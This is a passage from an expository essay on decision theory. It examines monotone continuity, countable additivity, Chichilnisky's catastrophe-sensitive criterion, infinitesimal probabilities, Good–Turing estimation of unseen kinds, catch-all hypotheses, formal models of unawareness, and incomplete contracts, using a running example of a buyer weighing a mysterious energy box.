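The Archimedean axiom concerns changes in the probabilities of fixed outcomes, while monotone continuity concerns events. Savage's postulates yield a finitely additive probability, meaning that if no two of a finite number of events can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Monotone continuity strengthens this to countable additivity, which extends the rule to an infinite sequence of such events.

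Suppose the buyer is sure that a dead box will start one day but has no idea when. If she gives day 1 a probability of 1/2, day 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on, the probabilities of all the days add up to 1, as countable additivity requires. But if she thinks every day is equally probable, she must give each day a probability of zero, because any positive number, repeated over enough days, would add up to more than 1. These probabilities can still satisfy finite additivity, since the probability that the box starts within a thousand days is the sum of a thousand zeros and the probability that it starts later is 1. They violate countable additivity, because the box is certain to start on some day but the probabilities of all the days add up to zero.

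*On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras* (Villegas, 1964) introduced monotone continuity as the counterpart of countable additivity for someone who only compares events as more or less likely. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie, 2019) states the condition for a sequence of events B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, each contained in the one before: if every event in the sequence is at least as likely as some event A, then so is the event that they all occur. The buyer who thinks all days equally probable violates this condition. For every n, she considers "the box starts after day n" more likely than heads on a fair coin. But no day comes after every day, so these events cannot all occur, and an impossible event is less likely than heads.

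Villegas proved that a probability matching someone's comparisons is countably additive exactly when the comparisons satisfy monotone continuity. With Savage's postulates in place, the more useful half of the proof is short. Let D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on be events of which no two can happen together, and let Rₙ be the event that one of those after Dₙ happens. By finite additivity,

P(D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …) = P(D₁) + … + P(Dₙ) + P(Rₙ).

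The events Rₙ shrink to nothing as n grows. Suppose their probabilities stayed above some positive number. Savage's postulates guarantee events of arbitrarily small positive probability, so some event A of positive probability would be less likely than every Rₙ. Monotone continuity would then make an impossible event at least as likely as A, which is a contradiction. So P(Rₙ) falls to zero, and the infinite sum equals the probability of the union. In *Monotone Continuous Multiple Priors* (2003), Marinacci, Maccheroni and colleagues extended the result to people who hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

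Mackenzie cites two arguments for countable additivity from the later literature, and the box can illustrate both. The buyer who gives every day a probability of zero should be glad to sell a ticket that pays $1 if the box starts on day 1 for 25 cents, a similar ticket for day 2 for 12.5 cents, and so on, halving the price each day. If she sells them all, she collects 50 cents and pays out a dollar whichever day the box starts. Nobody can sell infinitely many tickets, but the second argument needs only one gift, which pays 1/n dollars if the box starts on day n. The gift always pays something. Yet she is certain that the box will start after day 100, so that the gift pays less than a cent, and equally certain that it will start after day 1,000, and so on. The gift's expected value to her is therefore zero, and she does not care whether she gets it.

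According to Mackenzie, the economist Maxwell Stinchcombe concluded in 1997 that a failure of countable additivity is a sign of a badly specified state space. A theorem in Villegas's paper supports this view. He showed that one can extend any likelihood ordering of Savage's kind to one that satisfies monotone continuity. In the box example, one could add the state "it does not start on any day" and assign it the probability that the buyer could not place on any particular day.

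### Arrow's cent

The American economist Kenneth Arrow applied monotone continuity to acts. In the earlier example, the buyer had to keep preferring the box even if a start after some distant enough day led to ruin. Arrow's axiom extends this requirement to any preference between two acts. The preference must still hold when any consequence, however bad, is put into either act on an event far enough along any sequence of events that shrinks to nothing.

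Arrow tested the axiom on a choice between one cent and nothing. Under the axiom, someone who prefers the cent must still prefer it when it comes with a small enough chance of death. Arrow admitted that this "may sound outrageous at first blush", and suggested replacing the cent with a billion dollars. Many people would accept some minute risk of death for that much money. If so, the one-cent case differs only in how small the risk has to be.

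The economists Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, calculated the risk of death that would be justified in a similar choice, between 5 cents and 2 cents. The US Environmental Protection Agency has valued preventing one death at $5.5 million. At that rate, the extra 3 cents would justify a risk of 1 in 183 million, and the $10 bill across the street would justify a risk of 1 in 550,000. Nobody has reliable intuitions about the difference between 1 in 183 million and zero, so the sense of outrage is weak evidence against the axiom.

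Arrow called monotone continuity a "harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem". He seems to have been right about choices between listed outcomes with known probabilities.

### Chichilnisky's argument

Graciela Chichilnisky, of Columbia University, has argued since 1996 that the simplification is quite harmful because it makes expected utility insensitive to catastrophes. She also holds that many apparent failures of rationality are sensible responses to fear.

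In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) defines a ranking of acts as insensitive to rare events if it meets a condition on every pair of acts f and g where f ranks above g. For each such pair, there must be a probability ε above zero such that f still ranks above g however their outcomes are changed on any event less probable than ε. Chichilnisky's first theorem is that a ranking satisfies monotone continuity if and only if it is insensitive in this sense.

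For expected utility, the proof takes a few lines. Let all utilities lie between 0 and M, and let the expected utility of f exceed that of g by δ. Changing an act on an event of probability ε moves its expected utility by at most Mε. In the worst case f loses that much and g gains it, so f stays ahead as long as 2Mε < δ, or ε < δ/(2M). The proof requires a bound on utility. Arrow and others imposed one because otherwise some gambles, such as the St Petersburg game, whose prize doubles with every toss of a coin until the first head, have an infinite expected value. Without a bound, the proof fails because an outcome can always be bad enough to outweigh its improbability.

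The theorem is correct, but "insensitive" is a misleading name for the property. The threshold δ/2M depends on how far apart the two acts are, so an event with any positive probability, however small, can settle the choice between some pair of acts that are close enough. If a life is valued at $5.5 million, a 1 in a million chance of death lowers the value of an act by $5.50, so a person would refuse the risk for $5 and accept it for $6. Someone who ignored small probabilities would use a single threshold for every choice and disregard the 1 in a million chance even when she had nothing to gain by taking the risk, which nobody who maximizes expected utility would do.

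### A second term for remote events

Chichilnisky replaces monotone continuity with three axioms. A ranking of acts must be linear and continuous, where two acts count as close only if their utilities are close in practically every state. It must be sensitive to rare events, so that for at least one pair of acts no threshold exists. And it must be sensitive to frequent events, which excludes a person who cares only about remote possibilities. Her second theorem shows that every such ranking has the form

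W(f) = λ ∫ f(x)φ₁(x) dx + (1 − λ)⟨f, φ₂⟩, where 0 < λ < 1.

Here f(x) is the utility of the act in state x. The first term is an ordinary expected utility with probability density φ₁. The second is an average of f under φ₂, a purely finitely additive measure, meaning it has no countably additive part. The earlier probability that assigned zero to each day is an example of such a measure.

If the states are the days on which the box might start, the second term can be the limit of f(n) as n grows. Suppose λ is 0.99 and, whatever the day, walking away has a utility of 0.5 and buying has a utility of 0.505. Now suppose instead that the box kills its owner, with utility 0, if it first starts after day n. As n grows, the first term rises towards 0.99 × 0.505. The second term is 0 for every n, because the limit depends only on the days after n, when the utility is 0. The total approaches 0.49995,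 which is just below 0.5, so the buyer refuses however remote the danger is. If the original deal had a utility of 0.52, the total would approach 0.5148, and she would accept once n was large enough.

Chichilnisky thinks a person may reasonably refuse to take any risk of death for a cent but accept a small one for a billion dollars. In *The foundations of statistics with black swans* (2009), she adds that someone with an incurable cancer may be more inclined to take a risk for money than a healthy person would.

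She also finds monotone continuity hard to justify, because the periods after day 1, after day 1,000 and after day 1,000,000 are all endless, and she sees no reason why their probabilities must shrink to zero. One answer is that each period leaves out days that the earlier ones included, and every day is eventually left out. Another is that a person whose probabilities do not shrink to zero can accept trades that lose money for certain. In the example with λ equal to 0.99, suppose the first term gives the days probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The buyer's fair prices for the dollar tickets then add up to 99 cents, so she is certain to lose a cent if she sells the full set at those prices.

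The example also shows that Chichilnisky has given up little of expected utility. If the weights in φ₂ are positive and add up to one, the formula is an expected utility, taken with the finitely additive probability λφ₁ + (1 − λ)φ₂. The buyer in the example behaves like someone who puts a 1 percent chance on the box starting later than any day she could name. Savage's postulates allow finitely additive probabilities, and Chichilnisky (2010) acknowledges in *The Foundations of Probability with Black Swans* that her probabilities are a subset of Savage's. Her disagreement is therefore with the axiom that Villegas and Arrow added to his theory.

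The criterion is also difficult to use because many acts have no limit. If an act pays on even days and not on odd ones, f(n) never settles down. An appendix to *The topology of fear* tries to define a finitely additive measure on the number line by giving 1 to every set that contains all numbers past some point, and 0 to every other set. This rule is not finitely additive, because applied to the box it would give 0 to both "it starts on an even day" and "it starts on an odd day", although one of the two must happen. Covering such cases requires extending the limit. Chichilnisky explains that the known ways of doing so depend on the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without showing how to construct them. A person could decide to split the weight equally between odd and even days, but she could not write out a rule that covered every possible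 set of days.

### One lethal pill in a billion

The main evidence for the criterion is a survey that Chanel and Chichilnisky describe in *Valuing life*. In February 1998, the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an e-mail asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was lethal. They were asked whether they would choose one and swallow it if they would receive €152,450 (a million francs) tax-free for surviving.

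Of the 64 people who replied, 33 said no and 31 said yes. In January 2009 Chanel and Chichilnisky asked 57 of them the question again, along with 63 newer members.

| | No | Yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 33 | 31 | 64 |
| 2009 | 77 | 43 | 120 |

Fifteen of the 57 changed their answer, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the fifteen had had children in the meantime.

If those who refused were maximizing expected utility, a simple division of the payment by the risk implies that each valued their own life at more than €152 trillion. That was seven times the world's total income in 1998. Most studies of how people trade money against risk find values between $1.7 million and $7 million. Ignorance of probability is an unlikely explanation, since 84 percent of the 1998 group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic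 risks*, argue that risk aversion cannot explain the answers either.

The refusals do not show that anyone violates either continuity axiom, though they are hard to reconcile with the risks the same people presumably take when crossing streets. To violate the Archimedean axiom, a person would have to refuse however small the risk. The survey posed a hypothetical choice with only one size of pile and one sum of money. Chichilnisky's 2010 paper nevertheless cites it as evidence that some people refuse however large the pile is.

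The respondents' written explanations support different interpretations. One, who had become a parent, did not want to add any risk "however tiny it may be", which is the attitude Chichilnisky describes. Others said the money was not enough, which suggests that they did have a price. One person switched from no to yes after reflecting that everyday life involved much bigger risks for smaller rewards, which sounds like correcting a mistake. Chanel and Chichilnisky themselves think it plausible that those who refused had focused on the frightening outcome without considering what one in a billion means.

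Using the survey to support the criterion has a more basic problem. *The topology of fear* includes a corollary that the old and new approaches agree whenever the probabilities of all the events under consideration stay above some positive number. With a billion pills, no possible event has a probability below one in a billion. Monotone continuity also cannot fail on a finite list of states, because a sequence of events that shrinks to nothing must reach nothing after finitely many steps.

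Chichilnisky (2011), in *Catastrophic Risks with Finite or Infinite States*, extends the approach to finite lists, and Chanel and Chichilnisky describe the finite version as similar to a mixture of expected utility and maximin, the rule of judging each act by its worst possible outcome. Such a mixture can explain why someone refuses a pill that might kill her, since death is the worst outcome of swallowing it but not of declining it. But this explanation works only if she leaves other dangers off her list. Once she remembers that a car might kill her on the way home whether or not she takes the pill, death is the worst outcome of both options. The maximin part is then the same for both, so the choice depends on expected utility, and she takes the pill.

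### Infinitesimal probabilities

Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, sees the loss of countable additivity as a drawback of Chichilnisky's approach and looks for ways to avoid it. One starts from the observation, which goes back to Michael Jones-Lee's work in 1974, that ordinary expected utility already allows for risks that no money can compensate. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 0 to death, 0.9 to their present life, and 1 to life with unlimited wealth. A gamble with a probability p of death is then worth at most 1 − p, so if p is above 0.1, no payment is large enough to make them accept it. This explains why people would not play Russian roulette for any sum, but not why someone would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of death.

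For very rare events Hammond suggests infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal ε is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, so that adding it to itself any finite number of times never gives 1. Infinitesimals are not on the ordinary number line, but one can add, subtract, multiply and divide them consistently. Hammond writes the probability of an event as a series,

π₀ + π₁ε + π₂ε² + …,

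and compares two series by the first coefficient in which they differ. Every possible event has a probability above zero, utilities remain ordinary numbers, and probabilities remain countably additive.

If the buyer gives the energy box an infinitesimal probability ε, buying it has an expected value of 1,000,000ε − 100. Since 1,000,000ε is also infinitesimal, she keeps her money, and she would keep it even if the prize were a trillion dollars. She would take the box if the stranger gave it away, because 1,000,000ε is greater than zero. She would likewise accept an infinitesimal risk of death for a cent, and avoid it only when the options were otherwise equal. Infinitesimals thus have the opposite effect to Chichilnisky's second term, which gave 1 percent of the weight to a danger later than any day one could name.

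Infinitesimal probabilities are more interesting as a way to learn. A probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A probability of ε remains infinitesimal after evidence with any finite likelihood ratio, even the 10¹³⁶ of Mrs Stewart's card guesses. But if something happens that was certain if the box is real and had a probability of only ε if it is not, the buyer's odds that the box is real rise from about ε:1 to about even. Anna, who was certain that the box was a fake, could in this way remain certain for every practical purpose and still be able to change her mind. However, she would also have to give an infinitesimal probability to every fraud and error that might have produced the evidence, whereas Jaynes gave an ordinary probability to every kind of deception he could think of.

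In 1997 Hammond proved a representation theorem for infinitesimal probabilities when the number of states is finite. In 2015 he only conjectured that one could combine such probabilities with a theory of catastrophe and with decision trees that grow in unforeseen ways.

### A dollar at a time

Giving up the Archimedean axiom is drastic, as the example of the buyer who ranked everything by the risk of death shows. In 2001 the philosopher Larry Temkin asked whether one could keep it for ordinary risks and suspend it for catastrophes. His example, which Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz discuss in *Value and unacceptable risk* (2005), is a series of incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls a dollar at a time to zero. Most people would risk losing one dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one. But someone with a million a year might well say that no chance of an extra dollar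 is worth any risk, however small, of losing everything.

Stefánsson proves that a person can hardly say both. Number the outcomes from the worst, O₁, to the best, Oₙ, and make three assumptions.

- For any three neighbouring outcomes, there is some lottery between the highest and the lowest that is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Given any lottery between a better and a worse outcome, one can make the worse outcome one step worse and find new probabilities that leave the lottery exactly as good as before.
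- If a person is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, she is indifferent between X and Z.

The first assumption implies that the second-best outcome is as good as some lottery between Oₙ and Oₙ₋₂. The second implies that this lottery is as good as one between Oₙ and Oₙ₋₃, which is as good as one between Oₙ and Oₙ₋₄, and so on down to O₁. The third then implies that the second-best outcome is as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst, so the person with a million a year will after all accept some risk of losing everything for a dollar.

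To gain one dollar, someone who values every dollar equally would accept a 1 in 2 chance of losing one, a 1 in 3 chance of losing two, and a 1 in 10 chance of losing nine. No single step in the series looks unreasonable, including the last, where she would accept a chance of about 1 in a million of losing the whole million.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz had reached a similar conclusion, but with an assumption that amounts to independence, which Stefánsson rejects on other grounds. His argument is harder to reject because it assumes much less about how people should treat risk. But he shows that a person can avoid the conclusion by marking some outcomes as catastrophic and applying the first two assumptions only while the worst outcome in the lottery is not one of them. The chain then stops before it reaches a catastrophe. She can also add a rule that a risk of catastrophe is acceptable only for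 a large enough improvement. His example has ten outcomes, only the worst of which is catastrophic, and requires an improvement of at least seven levels. Someone at level 3 would then risk catastrophe for level 10 but not for level 9, and someone at level 4 would not risk it for any outcome.

How plausible this is depends on the catastrophe. For income, the line between catastrophic and tolerable losses has to fall somewhere, so a single dollar separates losses a person will risk from losses she will not. Stefánsson allows the line to be fuzzy, which makes the jump less jarring but does not remove it. Death is a better case for him, since there may be no series of small steps from a good life to being dead. He also discusses human extinction. Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe violates the Archimedean axiom, because someone who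 follows it would not accept any added risk of extinction to give one person another happy minute.

The dropped banknote example poses a difficulty for all such views. Stefánsson replies that people may be entitled to refuse such risks even if they usually take them. He adds that the possibility of a fatal accident may not occur to someone stepping into the road, in which case we cannot infer from her behaviour how she weighs death against money.

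### Rare dangers and missing ones

Chichilnisky calls her rare events black swans, and her examples include asteroids, earthquakes and market crashes, which people have already thought of. Her formula needs a utility f(x) for every state x, and an act has no utility in a state that nobody has described.

The second term values an act by the limit of its results in the listed states, so it cannot stand in for states the list has left out, even though its weight rests on no particular state. Clara, at the shop window, never thought of free energy. If the box is worth $20 on every day she considers, the limit is also $20, and giving the second term more weight would not bring her any closer to thinking of free energy. The same is true of the spectator at Babbage's engine. Someone who has only considered that the numbers go up by one will fill in the remotest terms by the same rule, however much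 weight she gives them.

Infinitesimals have the same limitation. They would let Anna give the energy box a probability above zero without changing how she acts today, but Clara has no event to assign an ε to. Hammond therefore treats rare events separately from what he calls "true black swans", for which he uses the growing decision trees.

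## Leaving room for the unlisted possibility, 1953 to 2001

Clara cannot give free energy a probability before she has thought of it, but she can ask how likely the box is to hold something she has not thought of. If she has opened enough similar boxes, statisticians have a way to estimate that probability.

### The chance of a new kind

Suppose Clara has opened 100 boxes from the same shop and sorted their contents into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds turned up once, five turned up twice, three turned up three times, and the other ten account for the remaining 69 boxes. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next box holds a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of boxes opened, or 12 percent.

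The estimate first appeared in print in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953). Good wrote about animal species and gave much of the credit to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot it.

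This argument may or may not be Turing's. Whichever of the 100 boxes Clara opened last, its contents would have been new to her only if no other box held the same kind, which is true of 12 of the boxes. In general, if a kind has probability p on every draw, the chance that it is missing from the first N draws and then appears on the next one is p(1 − p)ᴺ. The sum of this over all kinds is the chance of something new. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N draws, divided by N, is the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is nearly the same. Clara can therefore estimate the chance of something new without knowing how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

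The 12 percent has to come from the kinds she has already seen. If nᵣ is the number of kinds seen r times, Good treats each of them as if it had appeared (r + 1)nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ times. A kind that turned up once therefore counts as 2 × 5/12, or 0.83 of a box. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes the method as a standard tool, useful for example in estimating how common a pair of words is in English when the pair does not appear in a sample of text.

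Predicting further ahead is harder. Good and George Toulmin later estimated the number of new kinds in a further tN draws as tn₁ − t²n₂ + t³n₃ − …. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this estimate performs well for t up to 1 but can become unstable beyond that, so Clara can predict over roughly as many new boxes as she has already opened. For her next 100 boxes, the sum begins 12 − 5 + 3. For her next 1,000, it begins 120 − 500 + 3,000.

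The estimate is also of little use for very rare surprises. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) gives a new proof that the estimate's expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. After a million draws, that still allows a typical error of around 1 in 1,000. Good said that his results apply better the larger n₁ is. After a million sunrises n₁ is zero, so the estimated chance that tomorrow brings something else is also zero, which is the same certainty as Hume's full proof.

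### Predicting new kinds without naming them

In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule that never gives a new kind a chance of zero. If Clara starts with no known kinds, after N boxes the chance of a new kind is 1/(N + 1), and the chance of a kind she has seen n times is n/(N + 1). After a million sunrises, the chance of something new is about one in a million, almost the same as under Laplace's rule of succession.

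*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) describes an urn that can keep producing new colours. It starts with one black ball. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of a new colour, and whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the black ball has a weight of θ instead of 1, the chance of a new colour after N draws is θ/(N + θ).

To allow probabilities for kinds that no one has conceived of, Zabell draws on the work of the mathematician John Kingman. He drops the names of the kinds and records only which observations were alike. If the first and third boxes match and the second does not, the record is {1, 3}, {2}. Clara can assign probabilities to such records before she opens any boxes. The main assumption is that order does not matter, so the record {1, 2}, {3} has to be as probable as {1}, {2, 3}, because both consist of one pair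 and one single box.

Kingman proved in 1978 that someone who accepts this assumption for any number of boxes has the same probabilities as someone who thinks the boxes are independent draws from a fixed population of unknown make-up. If the draws went on forever, a kind seen for the first time would either never appear again or appear infinitely often. De Morgan's rule follows from what Zabell regards as the natural way to express ignorance about the population.

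The rule has an odd feature, which is that the chance of a new kind depends only on N. It gives Clara a chance of 1 in 101, even though 30 of her first 100 boxes held something new when she opened them. In the 1990s Jim Pitman and Zabell studied a version with a second parameter α, at least 0 and less than 1. When k kinds have appeared so far, the chance of a new one is

(αk + θ)/(N + θ),

and the chance of a kind seen n times is (n − α)/(N + θ). With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, Clara's chance of a new kind is 16 percent.

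Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, derives this formula from choices, much as Savage derived probabilities. Clara bets on which boxes match instead of on what they contain. Her probabilities must fit the formula if she maximizes expected utility with countably additive probabilities, rules out no pattern of matches, ignores order, and meets two conditions on prices. After a given number of boxes, the price she would pay for a bet on a known kind must depend only on how often that kind has appeared, and the price she would pay for a bet on a new kind must depend only on how many kinds have appeared.

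Two prices are enough to find α and θ. Suppose three boxes have held one spring and two batteries, and Clara's utility is linear in dollars. If a bet that pays a dollar on another spring is worth 12.5 cents to her, and a bet that pays a dollar on something new is worth 50 cents, then α is 0.5 and θ is 1.

Schipper concedes that every successful inventor can claim her circumstances were unique, and that some discoveries change the world. Someone who funds hundreds of similar laboratories may reasonably ignore the order of their results, but a buyer facing a stranger who says he has free energy has no such series of similar cases.

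Clara also can't work out what something new would be worth from the chance of finding it. Schipper's bets have a stated prize, unlike a real box. She could use the average value of her earlier surprises, which would be sensible if the next one is likely to be a better spring. The average would be a poor guide if one of the kinds she has never seen is worth more than all the others combined.

### The catch-all hypothesis

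Scientific hypotheses do not come from a single source, so it is unclear how much probability to leave for those nobody has proposed. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Savage in a discussion published in 1962, part of which is reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Barnard pointed out that the probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and he thought it "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses".

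Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, gives the example of general relativity, which no nineteenth-century physicist had considered. If physicists had assigned a total probability of one to the theories they had considered, the probability of general relativity would have had to start at zero and stay there.

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony wanted people to reserve some probability for the possibility that none of the hypotheses they had listed was true. His 1970 essay "Scientific Inference" added this possibility to the list as a catch-all hypothesis. This was part of a view he called tempered personalism, which also required people to give every seriously proposed hypothesis enough probability that evidence could lead them to prefer it to its rivals. In *Vindication*, a later reply to a critic, Shimony conceded that his a priori arguments for the view had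 weaknesses, but he still thought some arguments of that kind were necessary.

It is hard to say how large the reserve should be. If it is too small, a true theory proposed later will need an enormous amount of evidence. If it is too large, no theory on the list can ever become probable. Counting past scientific revolutions would help only if they resembled draws from a fixed population, which is doubtful.

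Even if everyone agreed on the reserve, Bayes's rule would still get stuck. Let H₁ to Hₙ be the listed hypotheses and C the catch-all. Then

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ)P(Hₙ) + P(E | C)P(C)].

Every term needs a likelihood, including the term for C, the possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of. Nobody can calculate that likelihood, P(E | C), because it is an average of the probability of the evidence under every unconceived hypothesis, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is.

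The buyer's laboratory test shows how much can depend on this number. Before the test, she assigned a probability of one in a million to a fraud that would pass and one in a billion to new physics. Suppose she also reserves one in a thousand for the catch-all, and the box passes.

| P(passes, given the catch-all) | New physics after the test | Catch-all after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
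| 0.001 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

If the box is worthless under the catch-all, her threshold is 1 in 10,000, so she should buy in the first two rows and not in the others, but she cannot tell which row applies.

The odds between fraud and new physics are 1,000 to 1 in every row, because the catch-all cancels when the probability of one listed hypothesis is divided by that of another. A scientist who only wants to know which of two theories has more support can ignore the catch-all, but a buyer has to consider it because she is comparing the box with $100. In the last row, her decision depends almost entirely on what the box would be worth if the truth were something nobody has described. The economist Mark Machina wrote, in a passage that Dominitz and Manski quote, that such a state has "a very ill-defined consequence".

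Another complication is that the catch-all covers less as people learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a new disease. Before its discovery, a doctor's catch-all included it among the unknown causes of a patient's symptoms. Afterwards the disease is a separate hypothesis, and the catch-all no longer includes it.

Romanovskiy argues against giving the catch-all a definite prior or likelihood. He also thinks it can sometimes be left out, though Chloé de Canson has since defended the catch-all. Leaving both numbers indefinite is honest, but it gives the buyer only a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, which includes her threshold.

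### The impossibility result of 1998

Unlike the buyer, Clara has not noticed that her list might be incomplete. In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini asked whether a state space can represent such a person. They used the standard model of knowledge, in which each event E has a set K(E) of the states in which Clara knows that E is true. They added a set U(E) of the states in which she is unaware of E, and imposed three conditions.

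- If Clara is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular, though she may know that she has overlooked something.

These seem hard to deny. The standard model also assumes that a person knows whatever is true in every state.

Let E be "the box makes free energy", and suppose that Clara is unaware of E in some state. By the second condition, she is also unaware of U(E). The first condition, applied to U(E), then implies that she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by the third condition, she does not know U(E) in any state. "Clara does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, so she must know it. This contradiction means that she cannot be unaware of anything.

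Dekel and colleagues also tried assuming instead that Clara knows everything that follows from what she knows. Under that assumption, she can be unaware of free energy only if she knows nothing at all.

John Geanakoplos had earlier suggested a less drastic change to the standard model. His example was a scientist who has never wondered whether the ozone layer is disintegrating. If the layer is disintegrating, a routine experiment goes wrong and she finds out. If it is not, she notices nothing and, in the model, regards both states as possible. Dekel and colleagues were puzzled that she could consider disintegration possible without having thought of it.

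They traced the trouble to these models' use of the same states to describe the world both for the economist and for Clara. If she has overlooked something, her descriptions ought to leave it out. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper later separated the two descriptions by using several state spaces, some richer than others. In Clara's space, the box holds a battery, a spring or nothing, and "it makes free energy" is neither true nor false. A richer space splits each of her states according to whether the box makes free energy.

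*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) defines unawareness in terms of choices. A person is unaware of an event if the event and its negation are both null in Savage's sense. Anna is certain that the box is a fake, so only free energy is null for her. She still cares a great deal about what she gets if the box does not make energy. The definition is neat but would be awkward to test, because offering Clara a bet on free energy would make her aware of it.

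### Paying to keep options open

The economist David Kreps found a way to detect whether people allow for unforeseen events without naming those events. He reasoned that people who suspect they cannot foresee everything will pay to avoid committing themselves. Suppose the shop offers Clara, for $3, the right to buy the box for $100 at any time this year. The box is worth less than $100 in every case she has thought of, so the right is worth nothing in any of them. If she pays the $3 anyway, she seems to be allowing for a case she has not thought of.

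An observer who cannot see Clara's list would have to work backwards from her choices. Kreps showed that if a person's preferences among menus of options satisfy certain axioms, she behaves as if she valued a menu M at

V(M) = Σₕ max U(b, h),

where the maximum is over the options b in M. She acts as if she will learn which of several states h is the true one and then pick the best option left on the menu. The observer infers the states from her choices, so nobody has to list them in advance.

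A diner deciding which restaurant to book might prefer longer menus to shorter ones and not care which dishes are on them. At least two sets of future moods would explain this preference, so we cannot tell from it which moods she expects.

| Dish | Utility in moods 1, 2, 3 | Utility in moods 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Duck | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Eggs | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

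With the first set of moods, menus of one, two and three dishes have values of 1, 2 and 3. With the second set, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets rank the menus in the same order, as would all six moods combined, so her choices cannot show which moods she has in mind or how many.

In a 2001 paper, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose one restaurant serves chicken and duck, and another serves chicken and a surprise dish, which is either duck or eggs depending on a coin toss. Under the first set of moods, both restaurants have a value of 2. Under the second set, the restaurant that always has duck is worth 5 and the other 4.5. Asking the person whether she prefers the restaurant that always has duck therefore distinguishes the two sets. More generally, they proved that if she values lotteries by their expected utility in each state, only one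 set of states fits all her choices among such menus.

The theorem does not determine how probable each state is, since a mood that is twice as likely but matters half as much leads to the same choices. It also does not show that anything was unforeseen, because a diner who knows exactly which three moods she might be in would choose the same way as one with a vague sense that something might come up. Dekel and colleagues remarked in their 1998 survey that nobody had yet found a thought experiment in which unforeseen events lead to reasonable choices that the standard theory cannot explain. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 examples had described such choices for unknown probabilities.

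### Contracts for things nobody can describe

Maybe Clara does not need to know what is in the box as long as she has probabilities for what it might be worth. In 1970 Peter Fishburn suggested constructing the states from the payoffs. "The box is worth nothing", "the box is worth $1" and so on form a complete list, whatever the box contains. In 1999 two pairs of economists disagreed about whether payoffs are enough when people write contracts.

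Oliver Hart and John Moore helped develop a theory of why contracts often settle who controls an asset instead of what to do in every event. Part of the explanation was that the parties cannot describe some future events in advance and cannot prove others to a court. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied that neither problem has to matter. If the parties know the probabilities of their possible payoffs, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the descriptions later, under rules that penalize lying.

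Suppose Clara orders a device that nobody can describe yet, at a price halfway between its value to her and its cost to the maker. It turns out to be worth $100 to her and to cost $10 to make, so the price should be $55. She and the maker both know these figures, but a court can't check them. If she claims the device is worth only $60, the price drops to $35.

The contract can deter this by letting the maker challenge her. If challenged, she pays a large fine and is offered the device for $62. Someone who really valued it at $60 would refuse, and the maker would pay a fine for a false accusation. Clara would accept, because she still gains $38 on the device, and accepting would show that she lied. The maker would then collect her fine. Since Clara can foresee this, she tells the truth from the start.

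Hart and Moore answered that such schemes work only if the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. If Clara refuses the $62 offer, the device goes unsold even though both sides would gain from a sale, so they would probably strike a new bargain, perhaps at $55 again. She would then gain $45 instead of $38, so she would refuse even if she had lied. Since refusing no longer shows that she was honest, the maker does not dare to challenge her. In Hart and Moore's model, when the parties cannot rule out renegotiation and the future is complicated enough, a detailed contract achieves hardly more than no contract.

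This is a good reply about contracts, but it keeps Maskin and Tirole's assumption about payoffs. As Dominitz and Manski observe, both pairs of economists used probabilities and expected utility. Dekel and colleagues doubted that people who cannot foresee events can correctly anticipate what those events will be worth to them, and Clara's case supports the doubt. She can write down "the box is worth a million dollars" as a state. But if she has thought only of batteries and springs, she has no reason to give that state a probability of 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a billion, and the decision to buy depends on which probability she uses.

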